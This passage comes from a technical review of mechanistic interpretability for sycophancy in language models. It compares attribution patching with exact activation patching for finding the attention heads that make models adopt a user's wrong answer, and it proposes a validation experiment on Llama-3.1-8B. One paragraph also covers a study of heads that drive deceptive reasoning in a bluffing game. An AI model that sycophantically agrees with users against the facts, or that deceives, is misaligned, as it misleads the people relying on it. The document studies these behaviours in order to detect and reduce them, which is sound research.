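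Training a small correction to the keys of the decision heads raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across the four models and left about 95% or more of the clean decisions unchanged. The same kind of correction to random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters.

### MLP layers

Sun and colleagues found that MLP layers had much smaller effects than the decision heads. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar pattern in groups of models that pass answers to one another. They traced the switch from correct to incorrect answers to layers 14–18, where the effect came through attention and MLP layers contributed negligibly.

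Pandey found larger MLP effects in Qwen2.5-72B by ablating 16 of its MLP layers one at a time. Ablating layer 78 shifted the logit difference toward agreement by 4.70 and layer 62 shifted it by 4.03, while layer 70 shifted it away by 1.72. The two shifts toward agreement are about as large as the effect of zeroing all 51 shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B, so a ranking of heads alone may leave out components that strongly influence the answer. However, ablating a layer removes everything it does, so these results don't show that the MLP layers respond to the user's opinion.

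### Agreement and disagreement over layers

Studies of whole layers largely agree on where the model switches to the user's answer. Wang and colleagues found that the output preference shifts in late layers and that the internal representations also diverge. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used medical questions followed by a hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Using the logit lens, they placed the switch at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. The first two are the layers at which retrieval starts in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The logit lens cannot detect the earlier arrival of the opinion, so these studies support the location of the retrieval stage but not that of the opinion heads.

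They disagree about authority. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is driven by opinion, and that models don't represent the user's claimed expertise internally. Joswin and colleagues found a steady gradient from first-year students to physicians. With a physician's false hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, from a baseline of roughly 60%. (They say that they used questions the models had answered correctly, which doesn't fit a 60% baseline, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

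Joswin and colleagues point out that they put the hint after the question, whereas Wang and colleagues put it before. Joswin and colleagues also use a third-person expert in a field where rank matters, while Wang and colleagues have the user describe their own qualifications. No one has isolated the effect of any of these differences, so it is too early to say that authority has no effect on the opinion heads. Patching activations from a prompt with a physician's hint into one with a student's hint, with the same wrong letter in both, would show which heads respond to authority.

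The other dispute is whether the model loses the correct answer. Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with a physician's hint. On questions where Gemma changed its answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They interpret this drop as erasure of the correct answer.

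A score that far below chance shows that the probes were reading the hinted letter. Without a hint, the correct letter is also the one the model is about to give, so the probes may have learned to read the model's upcoming answer. The model could still represent the correct answer in another form or at another token. One of their own examples suggests that it does. Under a false hint, Gemma reasons correctly through a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, then picks an option that contradicts its reasoning. Sun and colleagues could also still distinguish the correct option from the persuasive one in the option tokens that the decision heads read. The evidence better supports a change in which answer the model retrieves than a loss of the correct answer.

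## How closely approximate head rankings match exact patching

An approximate ranking is good enough if an experimenter would choose the same heads from it as from an exact sweep. Five statistics measure this, but each can look good even when the chosen heads differ.

| Statistic | What it compares | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | The scores themselves | Errors on all but the few largest effects |
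| Spearman correlation | The ranks | Good agreement on the top heads, because thousands of near-zero heads outweigh them |
| Top-$k$ overlap | The heads on both top-$k$ lists | How far down the missing heads fell |
| Recall | The share of the exact top $m$ heads on a gradient shortlist of $K$ | How many useless heads the shortlist contains |
| Sign agreement | The direction of each effect | Errors in size |

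For exact effects $x_i$ and estimates $y_i$ of $N$ heads, with $d_i$ for the difference between a head's two ranks, the two correlations are

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The formula for $\rho$ assumes that no two heads tie. Eight invented heads are enough to make the correlations disagree.

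| Head | Exact effect | Estimate | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.02 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 0.00 | 0.03 | 7 | 5 |
| H | −0.01 | 0.05 | 8 | 3 |

The head scores from attribution patching and exact patching have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Spearman correlation of 0.24. Heads A and B supply 78% of the sum in Pearson's numerator. Across the other six heads, the Pearson correlation is −0.80.

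The low Spearman value is also misleading. C and H are each five places out, so they lower $\rho$ by the same amount. But the error on H only adds an unnecessary exact patch, while the error on C can lead to missing a head with a real effect, about as large as the average for Chen and colleagues' ten strongest early heads. Recall distinguishes the two errors. A shortlist of four heads (A, B, H and E) contains two of the exact top three, and only a shortlist of all eight would include C.

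Top-$k$ overlap depends heavily on $k$. In the example, it is 100% for the top two heads, 67% for the top three and 50% for the top four. It also has to be higher than chance. Two random lists of $k$ heads share $k^2/N$ heads on average, which for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.4 heads at $k = 20$ but 244 at $k = 500$. Sharing 300 of 500 heads is therefore only 22% of the way from chance to a perfect match. A tougher baseline ranks heads by how much their outputs change between the two runs, without using gradients. The gradient ranking needs better recall than this baseline to justify the backward pass.

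Sign agreement is worth reporting only for heads with a sizeable exact effect, because the sign of a near-zero effect is mostly noise.

### Llama-3.1-70B

The most useful comparison for large language models comes from research on a different subject. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied whether heads that resemble human brain activity also matter for solving abstract patterns. The model sees three solved sequences and has to complete a fourth. Each sequence is made of words arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The corrupted prompts scramble the start of each sequence and give random answers to the solved ones. On these prompts, the patch replaces one head's output at the final token with that head's average output on the intact prompts. The effect is the change in the probability of the correct word.

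Pinier and colleagues scored the heads of Llama-3.1-70B with both exact and attribution patching, using the same prompts. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60.

| List | Overlap | Heads shared by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Top 50 | 90% | 0.5 |
| Top 150 | 91% | 4.4 |

The gap between the correlations is consistent with the worked example. The model has 5,120 heads, so 97% of them lie outside the top 150 and largely determine the Spearman value. The overlaps matter more for drawing up a shortlist. A gradient shortlist of 20 heads would have contained 19 of the top 20 from exact patching, and a longer one might have included the other one. Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

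This is encouraging for work on sycophancy because the patches restore the original behaviour at the final token of a 70B model, as they would in a search for opinion heads. However, each patch inserts an average activation rather than one from a matching plain run, and no user states a belief in the task. Overlap can also be much lower elsewhere. Zhang and Wang found 46.2% for the top five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, though short lists are harder to match. Pinier and colleagues also averaged each head's score over all trials before ranking, which lets errors on individual prompts cancel.

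Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching on 16 more models without repeating the comparison with exact patching, but they did test the rankings by ablation. Averaged over all 17 models, zeroing the top 12.5% of heads reduced accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of random heads. The heads with the highest gradient scores were therefore influential well beyond the one model with an exact comparison. But ablating hundreds of heads at once would give much the same result if the order within the group were wrong or if several strong heads were missing from it.

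### Robot-control models

Close agreement between approximate and exact rankings in one model is little evidence of close agreement in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The instruction was altered in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing a word with a more general term, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction. The components were the attention outputs of whole layers in the part of the model that generates movements, so these results don't cover single heads. The output measure was the squared error of the predicted movement.

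Wulff and Cangelosi computed attribution scores on 10,000 recorded steps, then patched a subset of the layers exactly.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 differs significantly from zero. The worst errors came from reversed directions, where the gradient estimates at four layers were slightly positive (0.0002 to 0.0013) while exact patching found strongly negative effects. Removing those cases barely changes the Pearson correlation, so the estimates for π0.5 are poor elsewhere too.

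Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output, possibly with saturation when a direction is reversed. Whole layers are also harder to approximate than single heads, and the slope of a squared error shrinks as the prediction nears its target. But the component type and the measure were the same for GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, so neither alone can explain the difference between the models. GR00T N1.7 processes the instruction in separate attention layers, while π0.5 uses the same attention for the instruction and the movement tokens. This might contribute to the difference, but with only two models that is a guess.

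Each model needs a separate check. If an exact sweep of Llama-3.1-8B matches its gradient scores, the two may still not match for Gemma or Qwen, or even for Llama-3.1-8B with another kind of prompt.

### Checks without an exact ranking

Some studies report evidence that could easily be mistaken for agreement with exact patching. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that drive spatial features, such as one that responds to "above", in a model that reads images and text. For the corrupted run, they replaced the image with an average over many images. They scored every head twice, once with the gradient from the intact run and once with that from the corrupted run.

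Batra and colleagues describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two versions. For the three features they show individually, the two top-three lists share two, two and one heads. Five out of nine is far above chance for a model of this size, but the choice of version would still change four of the nine heads an experimenter picked. Batra and colleagues also take absolute values at each token before averaging, so the scores cannot show whether the two versions agree on the sign.

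Even perfect agreement between the two gradients would not show that either is accurate. Suppose a patch lowers a later head's attention score from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope is 0.0025 at both ends, so both versions estimate a change of about 0.03 in size and miss 97% of the effect.

In their study of deceptive reasoning, Merrill and Srivastava tested heads as a group. They ranked heads by attribution patching on one bluffing game and kept the smallest set that at least halved the probability of a deceptive sentence. For R1-Distill Llama-8B, that set had eight heads. On new examples from the game, exact patching of those eight heads lowered the probability by 45.5%, compared with 2.5% for random heads and 3.8% for random heads from the same layers.

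In a second, less favourable control, inserting activations from unrelated deceptive sentences into the same eight heads lowered the probability by 34.2%, so much of the reduction came from disrupting these heads rather than from supplying honest activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 75.4% and 67.1%. The experiment did not include exact patches of the remaining heads, so recall cannot be calculated.

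### Approximation error and unstable rankings

Two rankings can also differ because they were computed on different prompts. Suppose two heads have true effects of 0.12 and 0.10, and each effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently of the other. Exact patching would put them in the wrong order about 25% of the time with 200 questions and about 40% of the time with 30. Comparing gradient scores from one set of questions with exact scores from another can therefore make sampling noise look like approximation error.

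Splitting the questions into two halves separates the causes.

| Comparison | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Exact and gradient scores on the first half | Approximation error |
| Exact scores on each half | Choice of questions |
| Gradient scores on each half | Choice of questions |
| Exact scores on one half, gradient scores on the other | Both |

If exact patching on two halves of the question set gives top-20 lists that share only 16 heads, a gradient list from one half that shares 15 heads with the exact list from the other is almost as accurate as exact patching could be. Comparing gradient scores between the halves requires no exact patches, so it is feasible for every head in a 70B model. A stable gradient ranking can still be wrong, though, because saturated attention may cause gradients to underestimate the same head on every question.

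The ranking of heads and MLP layers is fairly stable across prompts, but less so than the median of 88.6% that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG suggests. That figure counts components that appear on at least half of the prompts' lists. Components on at least 85% of the lists make up an average of 60.8% of each list, and those on every list make up 38.5%. A core of components therefore matters on almost every prompt, but a large share of each list varies from prompt to prompt.

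The choice of gradient method made a bigger difference. Li and Subramani also scored the components with RelP, and on the same prompts its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 with those from EAP-IG. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG's circuits were mostly MLP layers (more than 90% in the Gemma models), so the methods might agree more if only heads were compared.

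Li and Subramani didn't measure either method against exact patching, but the correlation between the two methods' rankings limits how accurate both can be. If two rankings each have a correlation of $c$ with a third, their correlation with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. When the two methods' rankings correlate at 0.36, at least one of them correlates with the exact ranking at 0.82 or below. That is compatible with good recall of the top heads, as the 70B results show, but it is a reason not to treat gradient methods as interchangeable.

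Méloux and colleagues examined this kind of variance in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They ran EAP-IG on resampled and paraphrased prompts, with different settings and with added noise, and found that the resulting circuits varied considerably in structure. They recommend reporting a circuit's stability alongside the circuit itself.

*Beyond Patching* addresses the same problem by averaging the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each task example, so that variation due to wording shrinks with the square root of the number of paraphrases. Within each layer, it then finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation between examples, and scores each head by its share of them and by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way. On the recipient-naming task in GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-scoring heads all belonged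 to the circuit that earlier researchers had identified. This result measures precision against a known circuit, but not recall or how closely the scores match the effects measured by exact patching.

Averaging over different wordings also works with attribution patching. An experimenter could state the user's opinion in four ways for each question and average the four scores, which halves the variation due to wording. The ranking then depends less on a particular phrase such as "I believe", but averaging doesn't reduce approximation error if the gradient estimate is wrong in the same way for all four wordings.

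### A shortlist and a random sample

Since agreement varies by model and prompt, an experimenter should measure recall in the model at hand. A full exact sweep does this in models of about 8B, where it takes hours. In Llama-3.1-70B, 200 prompt pairs would need 1,024,000 patched passes, so the check has to rely on sampling:

1. **Screen.** Score every head with gradients from the plain run and from the opinion run. Combine the top 100 by absolute score from each list. If they share half their heads, this gives a shortlist of 150.
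2. **Patch the shortlist.** Patch each of the 150 heads exactly on all 200 pairs, and rank them by these exact effects.
3. **Sample the rest.** Draw 300 of the other 4,970 heads at random and patch each on 100 pairs. Patch any head whose effect exceeds 0.06 in either direction on the remaining 100 pairs, and use only the second result, because the first is inflated by the selection.
4. **Patch random groups.** Apply the random-subset test from AtP* to the 4,970 heads, to limit how large a missed effect could be.

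With a standard deviation of 0.3 between questions, the standard error in step 3 is 0.03. A head with an effect of 0.12 would pass the first test about 98% of the time. If the true effects of the 300 heads were all zero, about 14 would pass by chance. The number would probably be lower, since the effects of weak heads should vary less between questions.

| Step | Calculation | Forward-pass equivalents |
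|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores from both runs | 200 × 6 | 1,200 |
| Shortlist | 150 × 200 | 30,000 |
| Random sample | 300 × 100 | 30,000 |
| Second tests | 14 × 100 | 1,400 |
| Random groups | 30,000 patches | 30,000 |
| **Total** | | **92,600** |

The shortlist and the sample together make up about 9% of the exact sweep. Each important head found in the sample represents about 17 important heads outside the shortlist (4,970 / 300). If the shortlist contains 20 heads with an effect above 0.1 and the sample contains one more, the estimated total is about 37 and the shortlist's estimated recall is only 55%. An estimate based on one head is very uncertain, but finding that head is reason enough to extend the shortlist.

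Finding no missed heads in the sample is again weak evidence that the shortlist is complete, because at 95% confidence there could still be up to about 48. The experimenter can improve the odds of finding one by drawing 200 of the 300 sampled heads from the 500 just below the shortlist and 100 from the other 4,470. Each missed head found then represents 2.5 heads in the first group and about 45 in the second, so the estimate needs separate weights for the two groups.

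The random groups can reveal missed heads that the single-head sample doesn't include. With the same 3% inclusion probability as before, and a standard deviation of 0.4 for a group's effect, the group test would rule out any missed head with an average effect above roughly 0.08. It is still worth running both tests, because the single-head sample doesn't assume that heads' effects add up, while the group test does. If the results conflict, heads are probably interacting, and the next exact patches should be on pairs or small groups of heads from the layers involved.

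## Whether gradient scores recover the agreement heads

The only direct evidence that attribution patching finds the same heads for sycophantic agreement as exact patching is one sentence in Pandey's paper. It says that both methods reproduce the paper's head ranking in models of up to 8B parameters, and refers to an appendix for the figures. That appendix reports only activation patching, and no other appendix gives results for attribution patching. The methods section doesn't list attribution patching either. The four causal techniques it lists are activation patching, path patching, mean-ablation, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream.

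Pandey may have run the method and left out the results. The code might show whether this happened, but the link to it is withheld for double-blind review. Pandey may also have used terms loosely, since the limitations section describes the paper's own head score as "a first-order attribution", although that score contains no gradient. Computing attribution scores for the 150 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would take only about 600 forward-pass equivalents, compared with 153,600 patched passes for the exact sweep that Pandey did run.

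The other head-level studies of sycophancy don't fill the gap. Chen and colleagues patched heads exactly, and Genadi and colleagues ranked them with linear probes. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* used path patching while holding every other head at its original output, so a change in one head can reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. An opinion head that acts by changing the output of later heads would get a low score, even though the calculation is exact. This ranking therefore can't serve as a reference for attribution patching either.

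### What Pandey's head score measures

The appendix does show how closely Pandey's own score, the size of the change in a head's output, matches exact patching.

| Model | Prompt pairs | Correlation of output change with exact effect | Correlation of exact effects for sycophancy and factual lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30 | 0.41–0.47 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 150 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.49 |

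These correlations say little about attribution patching. Let $\delta$ be the change in what a head adds to the residual stream, $g$ the gradient of the logit difference at that point, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The size of the attribution score is

$$|s| = |\delta \cdot g| = \|\delta\|\,\|g\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

Pandey's score uses only the first factor, $\|\delta\|$, calculated from average outputs. Suppose one head's output changes by 4 and another's by 1, the gradient has length 1 for both, and the cosines are 0.05 and 0.6. Pandey's score is four times as large for the first head as for the second, but the attribution score is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 are better treated as a baseline that a gradient method has to beat.

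Thirty pairs is a small sample, but noise is unlikely to explain the low figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey used different questions to measure the exact effects for sycophancy and for lying, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.93. They could not correlate that closely if they were mostly noise. The weak match more likely comes from the gradient score.

A ranking can also be stable across datasets without being accurate. Pandey repeated the output-change ranking for Gemma-2-2B on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions. The new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the one from TriviaQA, and the top 15 heads for sycophancy were identical. But the same score correlates with exact patching in that model at only about 0.6 or below.

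Large outputs can also dominate the ranking for reasons unrelated to the user. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads in the first layer ranked highest because their outputs are about 100 times as large as those in other layers. Pandey left the model out of the head-by-head analysis. A gradient would probably have helped, because later normalisation should make the logit difference less sensitive to each unit of such a large output.

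Direction may also explain part of the discrepancy in Llama-3.1-8B, where sycophancy and factual lying shared 21 of 32 top heads by output change but only 3 of 15 by exact patching. Pandey compared the directions in which the 20 top heads changed on the two tasks. Their average cosine similarity was 0.44, only seven heads were above 0.5, and at least one was negative. A head's output can therefore change a lot on both tasks but in quite different directions, which a score based on length cannot detect. Direction isn't the whole explanation, because the average in Qwen2.5-1.5B was only slightly higher, at 0.55, yet exact patching there found 11 shared heads out of 15.

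(Pandey gives the overlap of three heads as 2.8 times chance. With 1,024 heads it is 13.7 times chance. The printed figure matches what the 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B would give, and the p-value of 0.001 in the same row is correct for 1,024.)

The output-change score does find heads that contribute to the gap between the runs. Patching the shared heads together recovered 19.4% of that gap in Mistral-7B and about 13% in each of the two 70B Llama models, while random heads recovered 1% or less. But most of the gap remained, even with 24 heads patched in Mistral and more than 50 in each Llama model.

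Another of Pandey's tests is weaker than it looks. Pandey switched off every attention head and then restored the top shared heads one at a time. In Phi-4, restoring a single head brought the sycophancy rate to 41%, and Pandey concludes that this head is sufficient for sycophancy. But the intact model agrees with false opinions only 1% of the time. The model with one restored head is a poor stand-in for it, so a test of a head ranking should leave the rest of the network running.

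Pandey's work on sparse autoencoder features has a similar limitation, because it compares differences in average activation, and a feature can become more active without affecting the answer. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sycophancy and factual lying shared 41 of their top 100 features. Sycophancy also shared 24 with a task about the sentiment of film reviews, so some of these features probably respond to evaluating statements in general.

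Integrated gradients would be a natural next step for features because it estimates their effect on the output. If all the features move together from one run to the other, their scores should add up to the total change in the logit difference. This is a useful check on the code, but a correct total doesn't validate the individual scores, since estimates of 0.3 and 0.3 have the same sum as true contributions of 0.5 and 0.1. The top features would still need exact patches.

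### What to expect for early and late heads

Attribution patching should estimate the effects of late answer-retrieval heads well and those of early opinion heads less well. This is an inference from how the two groups seem to work, and none of the sycophancy studies above has tested it.

A retrieval head in one of the last layers adds the answer to the residual stream with little computation left before the logits. The final normalisation is nonlinear, but one head usually changes the stream too little for this to cause a large error in the gradient score. The argument is weaker for heads near the boundary, because 14 more layers follow layer 17 and their attention heads and MLP gates can respond nonlinearly.

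Opinion heads are harder to recover with gradient scores because later components have to turn their output into an answer. If retrieval heads do this by attending to the user's option, saturated attention can make the gradient too small to reflect the opinion heads' effect.

The estimate's error depends on how sharp that later attention is. Suppose the share of the gap between the runs that is closed equals the fall in the attention weight on the user's option, so a fall from 1 to 0 would close the whole gap. Suppose also that patching one opinion head closes 0.12 of the gap, the average for the ten strongest early heads. The table shows how far that head must lower the later attention score to do this, and the effect the gradient would estimate.

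| Attention weight on the user's option before the patch | Fall in attention score needed | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.122 |
| 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.089 |
| 0.982 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 0.038 |
| 0.9975 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.010 |

In the last row, the head would almost disappear from the ranking. But that would require it to lower the attention score by 4 on its own, which seems like a lot for one of several heads that carry the same signal. A moderate underestimate, as in the second or third row, is more plausible.

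Opinion heads might then drop out of a combined ranking but still be easy to find among early-layer heads. If they all act on the same later attention, each head's estimate is proportional to how far it lowers the attention score, so the estimates still rank these heads correctly against each other. An opinion head with an estimate of 0.038 would rank below a typical strong retrieval head, at about 0.118, but could still rank near the top of a list of early-layer heads. Ranking the two groups separately protects against this error and requires no extra computation.

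The evidence on later attention is mixed. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose outputs best revealed sycophancy with the 32 whose outputs revealed it least. The first group concentrated their attention on the later part of the dialogue, and one head attended to almost nothing else. Such sharp attention produces small gradients, but the study used prompts with pushback and selected the heads with probes.

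Pandey found that the top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to much the same punctuation and template tokens whether the user is right or wrong, and infers that the difference lies in what the heads copy. If the heads downstream of an opinion behave the same way, saturation would matter little. However, both of Pandey's prompts contain an opinion in the same place, and adding an opinion to a prompt that had none seems more likely to redirect attention.

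Taking gradients from both runs may not solve the problem, because a retrieval head could attend as sharply to the correct option in the plain run as it does to the user's option in the opinion run.

### A test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

This model is a good place to test whether gradient scores recover the agreement heads, because an exact sweep of its 1,024 heads takes only hours and Chen and colleagues have already located the two groups. Their screens limit the number of usable prompts. Even if the model could answer all 2,476 questions, a flip rate of 32.8% would give only about 810 pairs, and the real number must be lower. The plan below needs 300 pairs, with 200 for ranking the heads and 100 for testing the ones each method selects.

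1. **Patch every head exactly.** Patch each head at the final token, from the plain run into the opinion run and in the opposite direction. This takes 409,600 patched passes. Save the effect on each question as well as the average.
2. **Calculate the gradient scores.** Take one gradient from each run, which brings the total to 1,200 forward-pass equivalents. Compare each set of scores only with the exact sweep in the same direction.
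3. **Add two corrections.** Use RelP, which changes the backward pass through MLP gates and normalisation, and a correction for later attention, described below.
4. **Add a baseline without gradients.** Rank the heads by the size of the change in their outputs, as Pandey does.
5. **Rank early and late heads separately.** There are 544 heads before layer 17 and 480 from that layer on. Compare the top ten in each group with the exact top ten.

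The correction for later attention builds on the edge version of AtP* that Kramár and colleagues suggested. For each early head $u$, the experimenter removes the linear estimate of its effect through each later query and substitutes one that recalculates the softmax:

$$s_u^{\text{corrected}} = s_u + \sum_v \left(s_{u \to Q_v}^{\text{softmax}} - s_{u \to Q_v}^{\text{linear}}\right)$$

Here $Q_v$ is the query of later head $v$. In the earlier example, the uncorrected score of 0.64 included only 0.04 for the route through the late head's query, whose exact effect is 1.76. Replacing 0.04 with 1.76 gives 0.64 − 0.04 + 1.76 = 2.36, the exact total effect. The formula assumes that effects through different later heads add up, and it misses opinions that reach a query through an MLP layer. Pandey's exact path patching in Gemma-2-2B covers 275 edges, some of which could be used to check the edge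 scores separately.

The two corrections also help locate the error. RelP does not change the gradient through attention, so if it recovers the missing heads, the MLP layers or normalisation were probably responsible. If only the softmax correction recovers them, later attention is the more likely cause. Exact patching can confirm this by patching a missing head again while holding all later attention weights at their opinion-run values. If most of the effect disappears, the head works by changing where later heads attend.

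Two lists of ten heads drawn at random from all 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average, or about 0.2 if both were drawn from the same group. Beating chance is therefore too easy a test. A better standard is the overlap between the lists that exact patching produces on two halves of the 200 questions.

The experimenter should set the criteria for success before looking at the results. The following would be reasonable:

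| Result | Consequence for attribution patching |
|---|---|
| Both gradient lists come within one head of the overlap between the exact halves | Supports using it to draw up a shortlist |
| Opinion heads rank low overall but keep their order among early heads | Supports using it if early and late heads have separate shortlists |
| Two or more of the four strongest opinion heads fall outside the top 30 early heads, with either gradient | Counts against using it to find opinion heads |
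| Strong heads have the right rank but the wrong sign | Counts against using it to choose heads for an intervention |
| The baseline without gradients matches the exact list equally well | The backward pass adds nothing in this case |

The third criterion covers four heads because patching the four strongest was enough to remove most of this model's sycophancy. A method that missed two of them could identify many of the other heads in the top ten and still fail at the main task.

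The last step is to test the selected heads on the 100 held-out questions. For each method, the experimenter simultaneously patches the four early heads with the highest positive scores in the opinion run and measures how often the model still gives the user's answer. The test needs two control groups, one of random early heads and one of early heads whose outputs change as much as those of the selected heads but whose exact effects are small. Sampling error could account for a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between two methods, though testing both on the same questions should narrow this.

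Zeroing the same heads in both runs would show whether removing them reduces sycophancy without harming ordinary answers. A poor result wouldn't by itself count against the gradient estimate because, as Pinier and colleagues point out, attribution patching approximates replacing one activation, while cumulative ablation removes whole sets of heads. Patching the heads as a group would test the estimate more closely than zeroing them.

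A gradient method could also pick different heads but reduce sycophancy just as much in the behavioural test. In that case, several heads probably carry the same signal. The method would be good enough for suppressing the behaviour, but identifying which heads normally cause it would still require the exact ranking.

Gemma-2-9B, which spreads its opinion signal over more heads, would be a harder second test.
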